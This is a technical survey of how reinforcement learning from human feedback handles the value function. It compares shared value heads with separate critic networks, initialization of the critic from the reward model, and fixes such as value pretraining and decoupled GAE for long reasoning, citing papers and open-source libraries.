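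Huang, Liu and von Werra did not reproduce the summarisation results, and they call the training "time-consuming and brittle". A run took almost four days and cost nearly $3,000, at about $31 an hour. The reward went up, but the model didn't become the "smart copier" that Ziegler and colleagues had described. Judging by its outputs, it seemed to have overfitted in some way.

This is weak evidence about the original summaries, because the public code handles only the small model, whereas the published summaries came from one six times larger, and OpenAI never released the code that collected labels during training. But it does leave the shared value head with better evidence for short continuations than for summaries. Independent researchers have confirmed that it works for 24-token continuations. For summaries, which are three times as long and depend more heavily on the critic, the only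 support is a single set of runs from 2019, in which the policy learned to copy.

### Value heads in open software

The design spread more through code than through the paper. TRL, Hugging Face's library for reinforcement learning on language models, provided the class `AutoModelForCausalLMWithValueHead`, which wraps a pretrained model and adds a value head. In an earlier version of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation, the trainer expects a model of this kind and trains the whole model with PPO. For several years, anyone who followed TRL's examples was using the 2019 design.

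TRL did not copy the value head exactly. By default it fills the new head with random weights rather than zeros, so the value estimates do not start at 0 and the value loss affects the shared layers from the first update. TRL's users trained many models this way, which suggests that the zero start is not essential, though a random start might still make training somewhat slower or less stable.

The notes in TRL's source code, preserved in a stored copy titled *ppo trainer*, name OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project as the main inspiration, although OpenAI had by then moved to a separate value network. Like TRL, trlX puts a value head on the policy. The research group CarperAI built this library for PPO and a second method called implicit language Q-learning. In its tutorial *Implementing RLHF*, the software company Weights & Biases set out to recreate the 2020 results with trlX. The recreation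 uses a different critic from the original, which matters when comparing their results.

trlX lets users freeze the lower layers of the model and train only the top ones. This saves memory, because the frozen layers never change and can serve both the policy and the reference model. It also changes what sharing means for the critic. The value loss can no longer alter the lower layers, so it can't damage the general knowledge of language they hold, but the policy and the critic now have to share whatever capacity is left in the few layers on top. Some newer training code goes further and freezes the entire pretrained model. It then attaches two sets of small trainable weights (LoRA adapters), one for the policy and one for the critic, and switches between them. The two still share the bulk of the network, but neither loss can interfere with the other's weights.

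As of 2026, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation still lists the 2019 code and the 2023 reproduction among its references, but the trainer now leaves reward whitening off by default and takes a separate value model instead of using a value head on the policy.

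## A separate value network: Stiennon et al., 2020

A year after the first paper, OpenAI returned to summarisation, a task on which its earlier model had mostly learned to copy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained larger models to summarise Reddit posts and changed several parts of the method. One change was to use a separate transformer for the value function instead of a value head on the policy.

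### Better summaries from smaller models

The models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and followed the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Stiennon and colleagues first fine-tuned them on human-written summaries from the TL;DR dataset, keeping only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that length would distort the comparisons less. Labellers then compared 64,832 pairs of summaries. In 2019 labellers had judged samples while training ran, and their idea of a good summary had differed from the researchers'. This time the researchers sent out comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers and gave them regular feedback. On a shared set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73%.

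PPO then ran for 1 million episodes, with $\gamma=1$, $\lambda=0.95$ and four passes over each batch. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did even better, and it copied slightly less than the supervised model of the same size. By a measure based on shared word pairs, 46% of its summaries came from the post, compared with 49% for the supervised model.

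Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries, which cover more of the post and which labellers tended to prefer. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labeller's choice from which models had written the summaries and the log ratio of their lengths. They then set the log ratio to zero, equivalent to comparing summaries of equal length. This lowered the trained models' preference rates against the reference summaries by about 5 percentage points, leaving the larger model at around 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between that model and its supervised counterpart.

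These results show that the whole procedure worked. They provide little evidence about the value network's contribution, because the models, the labels and the way of collecting them had also changed since 2019. The case for a separate network consists of an argument about gradients and one small experiment in an appendix.

### Two losses on the same layers

Stiennon and colleagues used a value network that was the same size as the policy but shared no parameters with it, and they initialized the value network with the reward model's weights. They kept the policy and value networks separate because value updates could otherwise partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training.

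To see how that could happen, take a shared trunk that turns the text so far into a hidden state $h_t$. The policy gives token $j$ a logit (a score that the softmax function turns into a probability $p_j$) of $u_j\cdot h_t$, where $u_j$ is that token's output vector. The value head computes $V(s_t)=w\cdot h_t+b$. Training minimises the policy loss plus $c_1$ times the value loss, $\tfrac12(V-V^{\text{targ}})^2$. On the first update from a batch, before any clipping, the gradient with respect to the hidden state is

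$$g_t=-\hat A_t\Big(u_{a_t}-\sum_j p_j u_j\Big)+c_1\big(V(s_t)-V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)\,w,$$

and the shared parameters $\phi$ receive

$$\nabla_\phi L=\sum_t\Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial\phi}\Big)^{\!\top} g_t .$$

Gradient descent on the first part of $g_t$ moves the hidden state towards the output vector of a token with a positive advantage, or away from it if the advantage is negative. The second part moves the hidden state along $w$ to fit the value estimate to its target. The trunk receives only the sum of the two parts, and the second part does not account for how this movement changes the token probabilities.

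Suppose the critic predicts 0 throughout a batch whose average return is 2, and one token's return is exactly 2. If the program whitens the advantages, as the 2019 code did, it subtracts the batch average, so this token has an advantage of 0 and contributes nothing to the policy gradient. But its value error is still $-2$. Suppose also that the hidden state $h_t$ has two dimensions, with $w=(1,0)$, and that the policy is split evenly between tokens A and B, whose output vectors differ by $u_A-u_B=(0.5,1)$. If the trunk alone corrects the error, $h_t$ moves by $(2,0)$. The gap between the two logits then grows by $0.5\times2=1$, and the probability of A rises from 50% to 73%, although nothing in the data favoured A.

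In a real model, training the value head would reduce part of the error. The constant $b$ can fit an offset common to all texts without affecting the trunk. Differences between texts are harder to fit because they have to come from $w$ or the hidden states. The 1.3-billion-parameter model has about 50,000 output vectors in a space of only 2,048 dimensions, so a hidden state can move in practically no direction without changing some probabilities.

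PPO's clip gives limited protection when the policy and value function share layers. Once the clip stops the policy loss from pushing a token's probability further, the value loss can still push it through the shared layers, and nothing pulls it back. The 2019 code also clips the value loss, which slows this damage.

The risk of interference is greatest at the start of training, when value errors are largest. Many of these errors have the same sign, so their gradients reinforce one another across the batch, whereas whitened advantages average out to zero. Starting the value head at zero, as Ziegler and colleagues did, reduces this early interference. Using two networks removes it, because the policy's parameters receive only the gradient of the policy loss and the value network's parameters receive only the gradient of the value loss.

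Training the policy can also interfere with the critic. *DNA* (2022), which proposes a two-network version of PPO, argues that the policy gradient is much noisier than the value gradient and illustrates the risk with a toy problem. A single network with two outputs learned two tasks at once, while a pair of independent networks learned one each. The noise in the second task's training data was fixed, and the noise in the first task's ranged from 0.1 to 100 times that level. At low noise the tasks did not interfere, but as the noise in the first task grew, the single network eventually became worse at the second task, unlike the separate networks. So a shared trunk may leave PPO with a poorer critic even if the policy is unharmed.

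### The ablation

To test the change, Stiennon and colleagues compared separate networks with a shared network like that of 2019. They report that the separate networks clearly obtained more reward. The comparison takes up one short paragraph and one graph. (The caption describes the separate networks as the value function and the reward model, but this must be a slip for the value function and the policy. The 2019 design, which served as the baseline, already had a separate reward model.)

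The result is useful evidence that a separate value network helps PPO raise its own objective. It doesn't show whether people would have preferred the resulting summaries, because the outcome measured was the reward model's score, and the same paper found that optimising too far for that score eventually made summaries worse. The ablation section doesn't report how far each policy had drifted from the supervised model, so the policy trained with a separate value network may have scored higher only because it drifted further. With light optimisation, further drift would probably mean better summaries, but the experiment can't confirm this.

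It is also unclear which change produced the gain. Stiennon and colleagues mention, as a further advantage of separate networks, that the value function can be initialized from the reward model. They did this in all their main runs but don't say whether they did it for the separate network in the ablation. If they did, the experiment compared a critic already trained to judge summary quality with one whose head was untrained. The separate design also has about twice as many trainable parameters, so the critic doesn't have to share capacity with the policy. Finally, a poor value of $c_1$ would have hurt the shared network, and the description of the experiment doesn't give the value used.

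The stated explanation may still be right, but a higher final reward is indirect evidence of early damage to the policy. Measuring how well the policy predicted ordinary text during the first few hundred updates would have been a more direct test. Another would have been to keep the shared trunk but block the value gradient from entering it. If that had closed the reward gap, interference would have been the cause; otherwise, the critic's starting point or capacity would have looked more important.

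### Later comparisons

Another OpenAI group ran a test similar to that second one in the same month. In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. They argued that a shared network has an advantage as well as a disadvantage, because the policy can use features that the trunk learns from the value loss. This advantage was critical in Procgen, and simply using separate networks lost it.

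Their method therefore alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, PPO trains separate policy and value networks. In an occasional auxiliary phase, the policy network learns to predict values through an extra head, while a penalty keeps its action probabilities from changing much. The method learned faster than PPO with a shared network in nearly every game, even though that baseline used a near-optimal weight for the value loss.

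Cobbe and colleagues then tried a single network. During the policy phase they blocked the value gradient at the last shared layer, so that only the value head learned from it. During the auxiliary phase they let the gradient reach the shared layers too. This version did almost as well as the one with two networks. The harm evidently came from value gradients that reached the policy continually, with nothing to keep its behaviour from changing, rather than from sharing layers in itself.

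The Procgen agents learned visual features from scratch, so it made sense that the policy needed features from the value loss. A pretrained language model already has rich features, and a separate value network can start with a copy of them. Splitting the networks therefore probably does less harm in language than in Procgen. The Procgen experiments also gave a second reason to separate the two. The value function benefited from several passes over each batch, while one pass was close to optimal for the policy. Stiennon and colleagues report only that their PPO runs used four passes, though separate networks would have allowed different numbers for the policy and the value function.

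The closest thing to a repeat of the 2020 ablation on language models is in *Efficient RLHF* (2023). Santacroce, Lu and colleagues froze the pretrained weights of Meta's Llama 7B and trained small adapters added to it. One version had separate adapters for the policy and the critic, and another used a single set for both. Both started from the same fine-tuned model, which already had a language head and a reward head, so the critic's starting point could not explain a difference. GPT-4 judged the responses, and the table gives each method's expected win rate against all the other methods in the study.

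| | Instructions | Assistant dialogue | Reddit summaries | StackExchange answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 48.5% | 49.7% | 42.6% | 53.2% | 48.5% |
| PPO, one shared set of adapters | 50.4% | 52.1% | 43.1% | 40.4% | 46.5% |
| PPO, separate adapters | 54.1% | 51.0% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

On Reddit summaries, the task of the 2020 paper, PPO with shared adapters achieved almost nothing. In direct comparisons, separate adapters won 52.6% of the time, lost 23.7% and tied the rest. On assistant dialogue, the shared version was slightly ahead. The striking StackExchange result is harder to interpret, because the shared version learned to repeat its answers, but so did another PPO run in the same study that kept the policy and critic entirely separate. A smaller model, OPT 1.3B, showed the same pattern on two datasets, with average win rates of 47.5% for shared adapters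 and 52.3% for separate ones.

Santacroce and colleagues suspected that combining the two roles had made PPO's usual instability worse, but they did not test this. One set of adapters also has fewer trainable weights than two, so capacity remains a possible explanation. Still, the study removes the most serious doubt about the 2020 ablation, and it measures the quality of responses instead of the reward model's score. It also locates the problem more precisely, because the policy and critic in the better version still shared the entire frozen base model and needed separate copies only of the weights that training changed.

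### What a second network costs

Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that separate networks need more memory. They kept the weights in 32-bit precision during reinforcement learning because it improved performance, so each trained parameter takes roughly 16 bytes: 4 for the weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for the two running averages that Adam keeps. A value network of 6.7 billion parameters therefore adds about 107 gigabytes. If the frozen reward and reference models use 4 bytes per parameter, the total rises from about 161 gigabytes with a shared trunk to 268 with a separate value network. These totals exclude the intermediate results that each network stores during a training pass.

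Reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days for a million episodes, or nearly 28 seconds of GPU time for each summary of at most 48 tokens. "Learning to summarize from human feedback" doesn't report the value network's share, but a rough count of the arithmetic gives an estimate. If a forward pass is one unit, a backward pass takes about two, so each training pass takes three. With a shared trunk, an episode needs about 15 units: one each for the policy, the reference model and the reward model, and 12 for four training passes. A separate value network adds 13 more, which is nearly half of the new total. Its share of the GPU time is probably smaller, because generating text one token at a time uses the hardware inefficiently.

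With adapters, there is much less reason to make the policy and critic share trained weights. Santacroce and colleagues estimated that full PPO on Llama 7B would take 220 gigabytes per GPU, on hardware with 80. With one frozen base model, the version with separate adapters used 71.1 gigabytes and took 6.5 seconds per sample, compared with 67.9 gigabytes and 5.0 seconds for the shared version.

### Shared trunks at DeepMind

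In 2022, DeepMind continued to share parameters between the policy and the value function, with far larger models. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, which answered questions and backed each answer with a quotation from a web page. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a dialogue agent that could search the web and had to follow a list of rules. DeepMind trained both with advantage actor-critic (A2C), the older method that Christiano and colleagues had used for Atari games.

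| | Stiennon and colleagues | GopherCite | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size (parameters) | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Algorithm | PPO | A2C | A2C |
| Layers frozen | None | 48 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Critic | Separate transformer, same size as the policy | Small network on the policy's last layer | Small network on the policy's last layer |

In both DeepMind systems, GopherCite and Sparrow, the value function passed the transformer's final hidden state at each token through two hidden layers of 2,048 units. The policy and value function therefore shared all 80 transformer layers, including the 32 that training changed in GopherCite and the 16 that it changed in Sparrow. They shared layers to save memory. Sparrow's training also needed three reward models and a frozen copy of the starting model, and everything fit only if the models shared one copy of the lower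 layers and had their own versions of the top ones, which DeepMind called a hydra.

A value head on the policy's own layers does not always ruin a pretrained model, since GopherCite and Sparrow both shared layers this way and still improved with reinforcement learning. On a set of factual questions, raters judged 50.4% of the supervised GopherCite model's first answers to be both plausible and supported by the quotation, and 60.9% after reinforcement learning. On questions that called for an explanation, the figure rose from 36.4% to 46.3%. Reinforcement learning also reduced how often people could provoke Sparrow into breaking a rule.

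Several features of DeepMind's setup might have protected it from the damage that worried OpenAI. DeepMind froze 60% or 80% of the layers, so the value loss could not change most of the model's knowledge of language. A value function with its own hidden layers can also rely less on the trunk to fit its targets than a single linear layer can. DeepMind put the KL penalty directly into the loss, where its gradient pulls the token probabilities back towards the starting model's, whether the policy loss or the value loss moved them. GopherCite's training lasted only 520 steps, or 16,640 episodes, about a sixtieth of OpenAI's million episodes.

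Sparrow's training algorithm, A2C, was also less sensitive to errors in the value function. It used the value function only as a baseline, so these errors could not bias the update. In PPO with the $\lambda$ of 0.95 that Stiennon and colleagues used, the real score has a weight of only 9% in the advantage of the first token of a 48-token summary. If sharing parameters with the policy makes the value function worse, this harms OpenAI's version of PPO more than DeepMind's A2C.

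Neither DeepMind paper reports a comparison with a separate value network, which would have required much more memory at 280 billion parameters. Their results therefore don't contradict the 2020 ablation. A separate value network might have done better still, but sharing parameters with the policy worked well enough when there wasn't enough memory for two networks.

### The default in current libraries

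Open software has largely settled on OpenAI's 2020 design. In 2023, Santacroce and colleagues, who built their code on Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat, wrote that PPO needs at least the four models that Zheng and colleagues counted, with the critic starting as a copy of the reward model. SWIFT, a toolkit that supports many fine-tuning methods, uses the same four models and starts the critic the same way, according to its *RLHF* documentation. Its default KL coefficient of 0.05 and $\lambda$ of 0.95 match the 2020 paper's settings.

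SWIFT also gives the value loss a default weight of 0.1, probably a leftover from the shared design. With a separate network, this weight has very little effect because Adam's scaling of the gradients largely cancels any constant factor in the loss.

When Hugging Face moved TRL to a separate value model, it based the new trainer on a later reimplementation of the 2020 summarisation work. It tested the trainer on the same task, using a 1-billion-parameter model and a million episodes. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as judge, the trained model had a preference rate of 64.7%, compared with 33.0% for the supervised model it started from. This is good evidence that the separate design works outside OpenAI, though Hugging Face doesn't report a comparison run with a shared trunk. The trainer is now in the library's experimental section.

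OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* describes the policy and the critic as two independently optimised models. Users can give them different learning rates, schedules and optimisers. They can also freeze the policy for the first updates while the critic learns, so that the policy never trains on crude advantage estimates from an untrained critic. If the two shared a trunk, freezing the policy would leave only the critic's head to train. These options apply to PPO, which is still OpenRLHF's default, although the main example throughout its documentation uses a method with no critic.

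## Starting the value function from the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues initialized their separate value network with the weights of the reward model, which was the same size as the policy and had already learned to judge summaries. This does not work when the value function is a head on the policy's own layers, because what a reward model has learned about quality is spread through all its layers, and copying them into the policy would overwrite the language model.

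Many later projects adopted both the separate value network and its initialization from the reward model. There is little direct evidence that this initialization helps, and in 2025 researchers at ByteDance partly blamed it for PPO's failure on long mathematical reasoning. Whether it helps depends largely on what the reward model outputs for unfinished responses.

### What a reward model already knows

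A reward model and a value network take the same input and produce one number per token, so the reward model's weights can be copied into the value network without changing the architecture. The copied layers have already learned from tens of thousands of human comparisons which features of a summary raise or lower its score. A value network that starts from the supervised model has to learn this during PPO, while the policy is already being trained on the value network's estimates.

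The copy also starts on roughly the right scale, because the critic's main target is the score from this same reward model. The reward model's mistakes are useful too, since the critic has to predict the score a response will receive, whether or not people would agree with it.

The match is closest at the end of a response. Let $r_\psi(x,y_{\le t})$ be the reward model's output after it has read the prompt and the first $t$ tokens. Immediately after copying,

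$$V(s_t)=r_\psi(x,y_{\le t-1}),\qquad R=r_\psi(x,y_{\le T}).$$

Just before the last token, the text lacks only the end-of-text marker. If the policy is almost certain to write that marker, the true value is practically equal to the reward model's score, and the network receives nearly the same text whether it is estimating the value or computing the score.

Earlier in the response, the reward model's output and the value can be far apart. These transformers process text from left to right, so the reward model's output at the tenth token depends only on the text up to that token. At best, it is a judgement of a ten-token response, whereas the value function has to estimate how good the response will be once the policy has completed it. "My girlfriend and I have" is a reasonable opening for a summary of a post about a relationship, but a terrible summary. The reward model's output may not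 even be a meaningful judgement of the partial response, because the training loss applies only to the output at the final token and leaves the others unconstrained.

### Low outputs on unfinished text

In 2024 Hugging Face and academic collaborators published an open replication of the 2020 summarisation work, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They examined their reward models' outputs at each token and found that those before the end-of-text marker were almost always negative, for every policy and every reward model. In their printed example, the outputs for the first six tokens lie between −4.47 and −7.04, and those for the last few tokens rise steeply to a score of 0.65.

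That summary ended with "leave me alone?". The table shows what would happen to its last four tokens if PPO used a value network newly copied from this reward model, with $\gamma=1$ and no KL penalty.

| | "me" | "alone" | "?" | End of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's output after the token | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Value before the token | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 |
| Residual | 0.70 | 2.10 | 2.07 | 0.41 |
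| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | 4.91 | 4.44 | 2.46 | 0.41 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | 5.28 | 4.58 | 2.48 | 0.41 |

The content of the summary is mostly settled by this point, so a good critic would give all four tokens advantages near 0, but the copied critic gives "me" an advantage of almost 5. The result would be similar for a bad summary with a final score of −1, where "me" would still have an advantage of 3.5 with $\lambda=0.95$.

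These errors are large compared with the differences the critic is supposed to detect. For the 1-billion-parameter reward model, the scores of different finished summaries have a standard deviation of about 1.7, while the output within this one summary rises by 5.5 between the first token and the last. A critic that output 0 everywhere, like the zeroed value head of 2019, would have been closer to the final score at every token in the printed example except just before the end. The copy has better features than an untrained critic, but its initial estimates can be worse.

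Whitening the advantages subtracts the batch average, which removes the general positive level but not the slope. Tokens near the start of a response still have above-average advantages, and tokens near the end have below-average ones. This slope biases the policy's updates at the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95, but at $\lambda=1$ it adds noise without bias because the critic is only a baseline.

On short summaries, the damage probably doesn't last long. Even with the value loss clipped at 0.2, correcting an error of five points would take only about 25 of a run's roughly 1,950 batches.

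### The evidence from summaries and dialogue

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, a 2021 paper on summarising whole novels, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 models with 6 and 175 billion parameters. They wrote in one sentence of an appendix that they started the value function from the reward model's weights, which they "found helps learning". This was OpenAI's first statement that the copy helps. They show no comparison with another starting point and don't say what improved.

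Their labellers took more than 12 hours to read a book, too long for collecting thousands of comparisons, so a program cut each book into passages and the policy summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and the policy summarised the result. The process repeated until a single summary covered the whole book. The same policy wrote the summaries at every level, and for context it also read earlier summaries from the same level.

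PPO treated each of these summaries as a separate episode. Labellers had compared summaries of the same passage, or of the same group of lower-level summaries, and had judged them only against that input. The reward model could therefore score one node of the tree at a time, and Wu and colleagues trained the policy the same way. No reward passed between nodes, so the value function predicted only the score of the summary in progress. If the summary of an early chapter left out a clue that mattered at the end of the book, the final summary might be worse and score lower, but that score would not enter the return for the chapter summary's tokens.

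The episodes stayed short, with limits of 128 tokens for summaries of passages, 192 for the next level and 384 above that, though these were longer than the 48 tokens of the Reddit summaries. Wu and colleagues followed the 2020 hyperparameters, and with $\lambda=0.95$ the real score has a weight of only about 0.15% in the advantage of the first token of a 128-token summary. The critic's starting point therefore plausibly made a visible difference.

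The book results can't confirm it. Reinforcement learning clearly improved on supervised training at 175 billion parameters, and labellers who had read the books gave over 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7. But the last 175-billion-parameter model, trained on tasks from the whole tree, was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues list several possible reasons, including a bug and chance, without settling on one. (For its next large project OpenAI avoided starting the critic from a reward model of that size, because training such reward models could be unstable.)

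Hugging Face's replication is much more detailed. It used Pythia, a family of open language models, at three sizes, with four random seeds per size and the same learning rate throughout.

| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model agrees with human labellers | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Reward model agrees with GPT-3.5 | about 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

The policies also improved with size. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, and the two larger sizes beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. In two failed runs at the smallest size, the policies drifted about 50 and 85 nats from the supervised model and learned to run words together into long strings without spaces. The reward model gave high scores to these summaries, but GPT-3.5 chose them over the human-written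 ones less than 20% of the time.

All of these runs started the critic from the reward model, so they show that the practice is compatible with good results on short summaries, but not that it caused them. Hugging Face says that starting the critic this way can greatly improve the first policy gradients and reduce drift. It credits this finding to a 2023 paper by Michael Noukhovitch, one of the collaborators, and did not test it again. The two failures aren't evidence against the practice, because the policy found text that the reward model overrated, and even a perfect critic would have predicted those high scores.

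Zheng and colleagues compared starting points for the critic, using dialogue models with 7 billion parameters. They called the reward model a "less-than-perfect choice" because a critic must give feedback at every step, while a reward model scores only whole responses. They also tried starting the critic from the supervised model with a random output layer. Both versions converged to similar results, differing only in how stable the numbers were early in training. In contrast, leaving out supervised fine-tuning of the policy severely damaged the policy's command of language.

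Zheng and colleagues' experiments are the best direct evidence on the question, and they suggest that starting the value function from the reward model doesn't matter much. But the team ran them on a subset of their Chinese data, stopped them before the policies had reached their best, and compared training curves rather than human judgements of the responses. They could easily have missed a modest benefit.

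They also observed that the reward model was about as accurate after 200 of 1,000 training steps as it would ever be, yet PPO runs that started from it then gave unsatisfactory results. The reward model normally supplied both the scores and the value function's starting weights, so either role could explain this. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a reward model is a good starting point for the value function, because it measures only how the model ranks finished responses and would not reveal erratic outputs on unfinished ones.

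### Collapse on long reasoning

The strongest case against copying the reward model comes from a different kind of task. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5 32B to solve problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The model writes a long chain of reasoning, often thousands of tokens, before its answer. A program checks the answer and returns 1 if correct and −1 if wrong.

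When Yuan and colleagues used the standard recipe, a critic copied from a reward model and $\lambda=0.95$, performance fell as soon as training began and responses became much shorter. The trained model answered only 5.6% of AIME problems correctly. The checking program ignores length, so they looked for the cause in the advantages. They plotted values and advantages by token position and found that earlier tokens had lower values and higher advantages, the pattern Hugging Face's example would produce. They had also set the KL coefficient to 0, so no penalty limited how far the policy moved.

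Yuan and colleagues conclude that the policy came to favour early tokens and so wrote shorter responses. They don't spell out that last step, but a simple calculation makes it plausible. Suppose the copied critic's estimate rises evenly by three points between the start of a response and its end. In a response of 100 tokens, each residual is 0.03, and with $\lambda=0.95$ the early tokens have advantages of about

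$$\frac{0.03}{1-0.95}=0.6.$$

In a 1,000-token response, the same rise gives residuals of 0.003 and advantages of about 0.06. PPO would therefore reinforce the tokens of the short response ten times as strongly, even if both responses were equally good. Whitening would not change this, because it preserves the ratio of differences between tokens.

The collapse may also be partly due to the task. In the summarisation papers, the reward model provided both the critic's initial weights and the score. Here a program computed the score, so the copied network had learned to predict a different quantity, probably on a different scale. A copied critic doesn't always lead to shorter responses. Stiennon and colleagues' policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised models they started from.

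### How quickly the final score fades

Yuan and colleagues also blame the way the critic learns. Its training target is usually the advantage plus the old value. When the only reward comes at the end, this works out as

$$V_t^{\text{targ}}=\lambda^{T-t}R+(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}V(s_{t+l}).$$

The first term is the real score, and the rest are the critic's estimates for later tokens. The table gives the weight of the real score in the first token's target.

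| Length of response | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 tokens | 9% | 62% | 100% |
| 128 tokens | 0.15% | 28% | 100% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.000000000000000000006% | 0.004% | 100% |

The first weight in the table, $0.95^{47}\approx0.09$, is small but usable. Over 1,000 tokens, almost nothing is left.

The score can still reach the early tokens indirectly. The critic first learns from it near the end of the response. The improved estimates then enter the targets of slightly earlier tokens, and this repeats back towards the start. With $\lambda=0.95$, each round carries the information back roughly 20 tokens and can add errors. A 48-token summary therefore needs two or three rounds, while a 1,000-token response needs about fifty.

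This makes a bad starting point much more harmful on long responses. Until the score arrives, the targets for early tokens are the same copied network's estimates at later tokens. Training therefore corrects the reward model's low outputs on unfinished text slowly, and the policy trains on them in the meantime.

Yuan and colleagues' solution, decoupled GAE, uses two values of $\lambda$. The critic trains with $\lambda=1$, so its target at every token is the final score. These targets are noisy, but training with squared error averages over the noise. The policy's advantages still use $\lambda=0.95$ to limit their variance. Information about the score then reaches the early tokens through the estimates of the critic, which was trained on the score directly.

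They also offer a proof that training the critic with a different $\lambda$ adds no bias to the policy gradient. The proof removes the estimate for the current state, $V(s_t)$, which is a baseline. But with $\lambda$ below 1, the advantage also contains the estimates for later states, and errors in those bias the gradient. The proof therefore supports a narrower claim, that the second $\lambda$ adds no bias beyond what the critic's errors already cause.

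### Training the critic before the policy

Yuan and colleagues address the bad starting point by training the critic before PPO begins. They freeze the policy, generate responses with it, and train the critic on them with $\lambda=1$ until its error levels off. They call this value pretraining. Their full method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), combines it with decoupled GAE.

Zheng and colleagues had recommended much the same in 2023. In their version of PPO, the critic starts from the reward model and trains alone before the policy starts training. They found this made training more stable, and suggested it as a replacement for the usual warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from zero.

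Yuan and colleagues report these AIME scores for responses limited to about 8,000 tokens. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic and compares several responses to the same prompt.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| PPO, critic copied from a reward model | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |

With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The advantage was by far the largest in competition mathematics, which made up most of the training data. VC-PPO was barely ahead on Codeforces programming problems (12.8% against 12.6%) and slightly behind on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (48.8% against 49.4%). The improvement from 5.6 to 49.0 that Yuan and colleagues report in their introduction compares runs with different token limits, but the gain is still large when both runs are limited to 8,000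 tokens. The responses also stopped collapsing in length once the critic was trained in advance.

The experiments separate the two causes less well than they appear to. Three of the four scores reported for the run without decoupled GAE are identical to those of a run with $\lambda=1$ for both the policy and the critic, so the two were very probably the same run. In that case, the step from 5.6% to 29.4% combines value pretraining with a change of $\lambda$, and the further step to 41.9% shows the benefit of a lower $\lambda$ for the policy but does not test a higher one for the critic. Yuan and colleagues also report no run with decoupled GAE but without pretraining. There is good evidence that the whole method works, but how much of the problem the copied weights caused remains uncertain.

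With the critic's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, AIME scores clearly depended on the policy's $\lambda$. They were 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. When the policy's $\lambda$ is 1, the critic is only a baseline, so the policy evidently gained from relying somewhat on the critic's estimates. This seems to conflict with the finding by Wang and colleagues that critics predict the direction of small changes in value no better than chance, but both can be true if the benefit comes mainly from reduced noise.

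Pretraining seems to do more than correct the scale of the estimates. The critic's error fell quickly at first and then slowly, and Yuan and colleagues interpret the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens improve the chances of success. To test whether that phase matters, they ran 100 steps of PPO with critics pretrained for 50, 100 and 150 steps. The resulting policies scored 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1% on AIME. They attribute the drop at 150 to overfitting, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so differences of this size could also be chance.

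If the critic trains to convergence before PPO starts, the source of its initial weights matters less. This pretraining replaces the reward model's misleading outputs and can preserve any useful features in its layers. ByteDance kept the pretraining step in VAPO, a later method for reasoning models.

### A value function that stays frozen

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, go further and drop the reward model from the reinforcement learning stage. Their method, decoupled value policy optimisation, first trains a value model on the data that would otherwise train a reward model, then freezes it and uses its output for each token directly as the advantage in PPO's clipped objective. Policy training uses no scores of finished responses, so the policy depends entirely on the value model.

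They justify this by claiming that training a reward model and then a critic is "informationally equivalent" to training a value model directly. They argue that no new human judgements are added once the preference data are complete, so a critic that learns from a fixed reward model can't add any information.

A value function depends on the policy as well as on human preferences. It cannot be determined from a reward model alone, which contains no information about how the policy will continue a text. Given samples from the current policy as well, one can estimate the value of any unfinished text. The value of a finished response is its reward model score, so a perfect value function contains the reward model.

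Suppose a model can begin a solution with method A or method B. At first it succeeds 30% of the time with A and 50% with B, so a value model trained at that stage correctly rates B higher. Later the policy's success rate with A rises to 80%. A reward model's scores on new samples would reflect the change, and an ordinary critic would learn from them. A frozen value model would keep pushing the policy towards B. Its estimate for A would be out of date, even though neither the preference data nor the quality of any given finished answer had changed.

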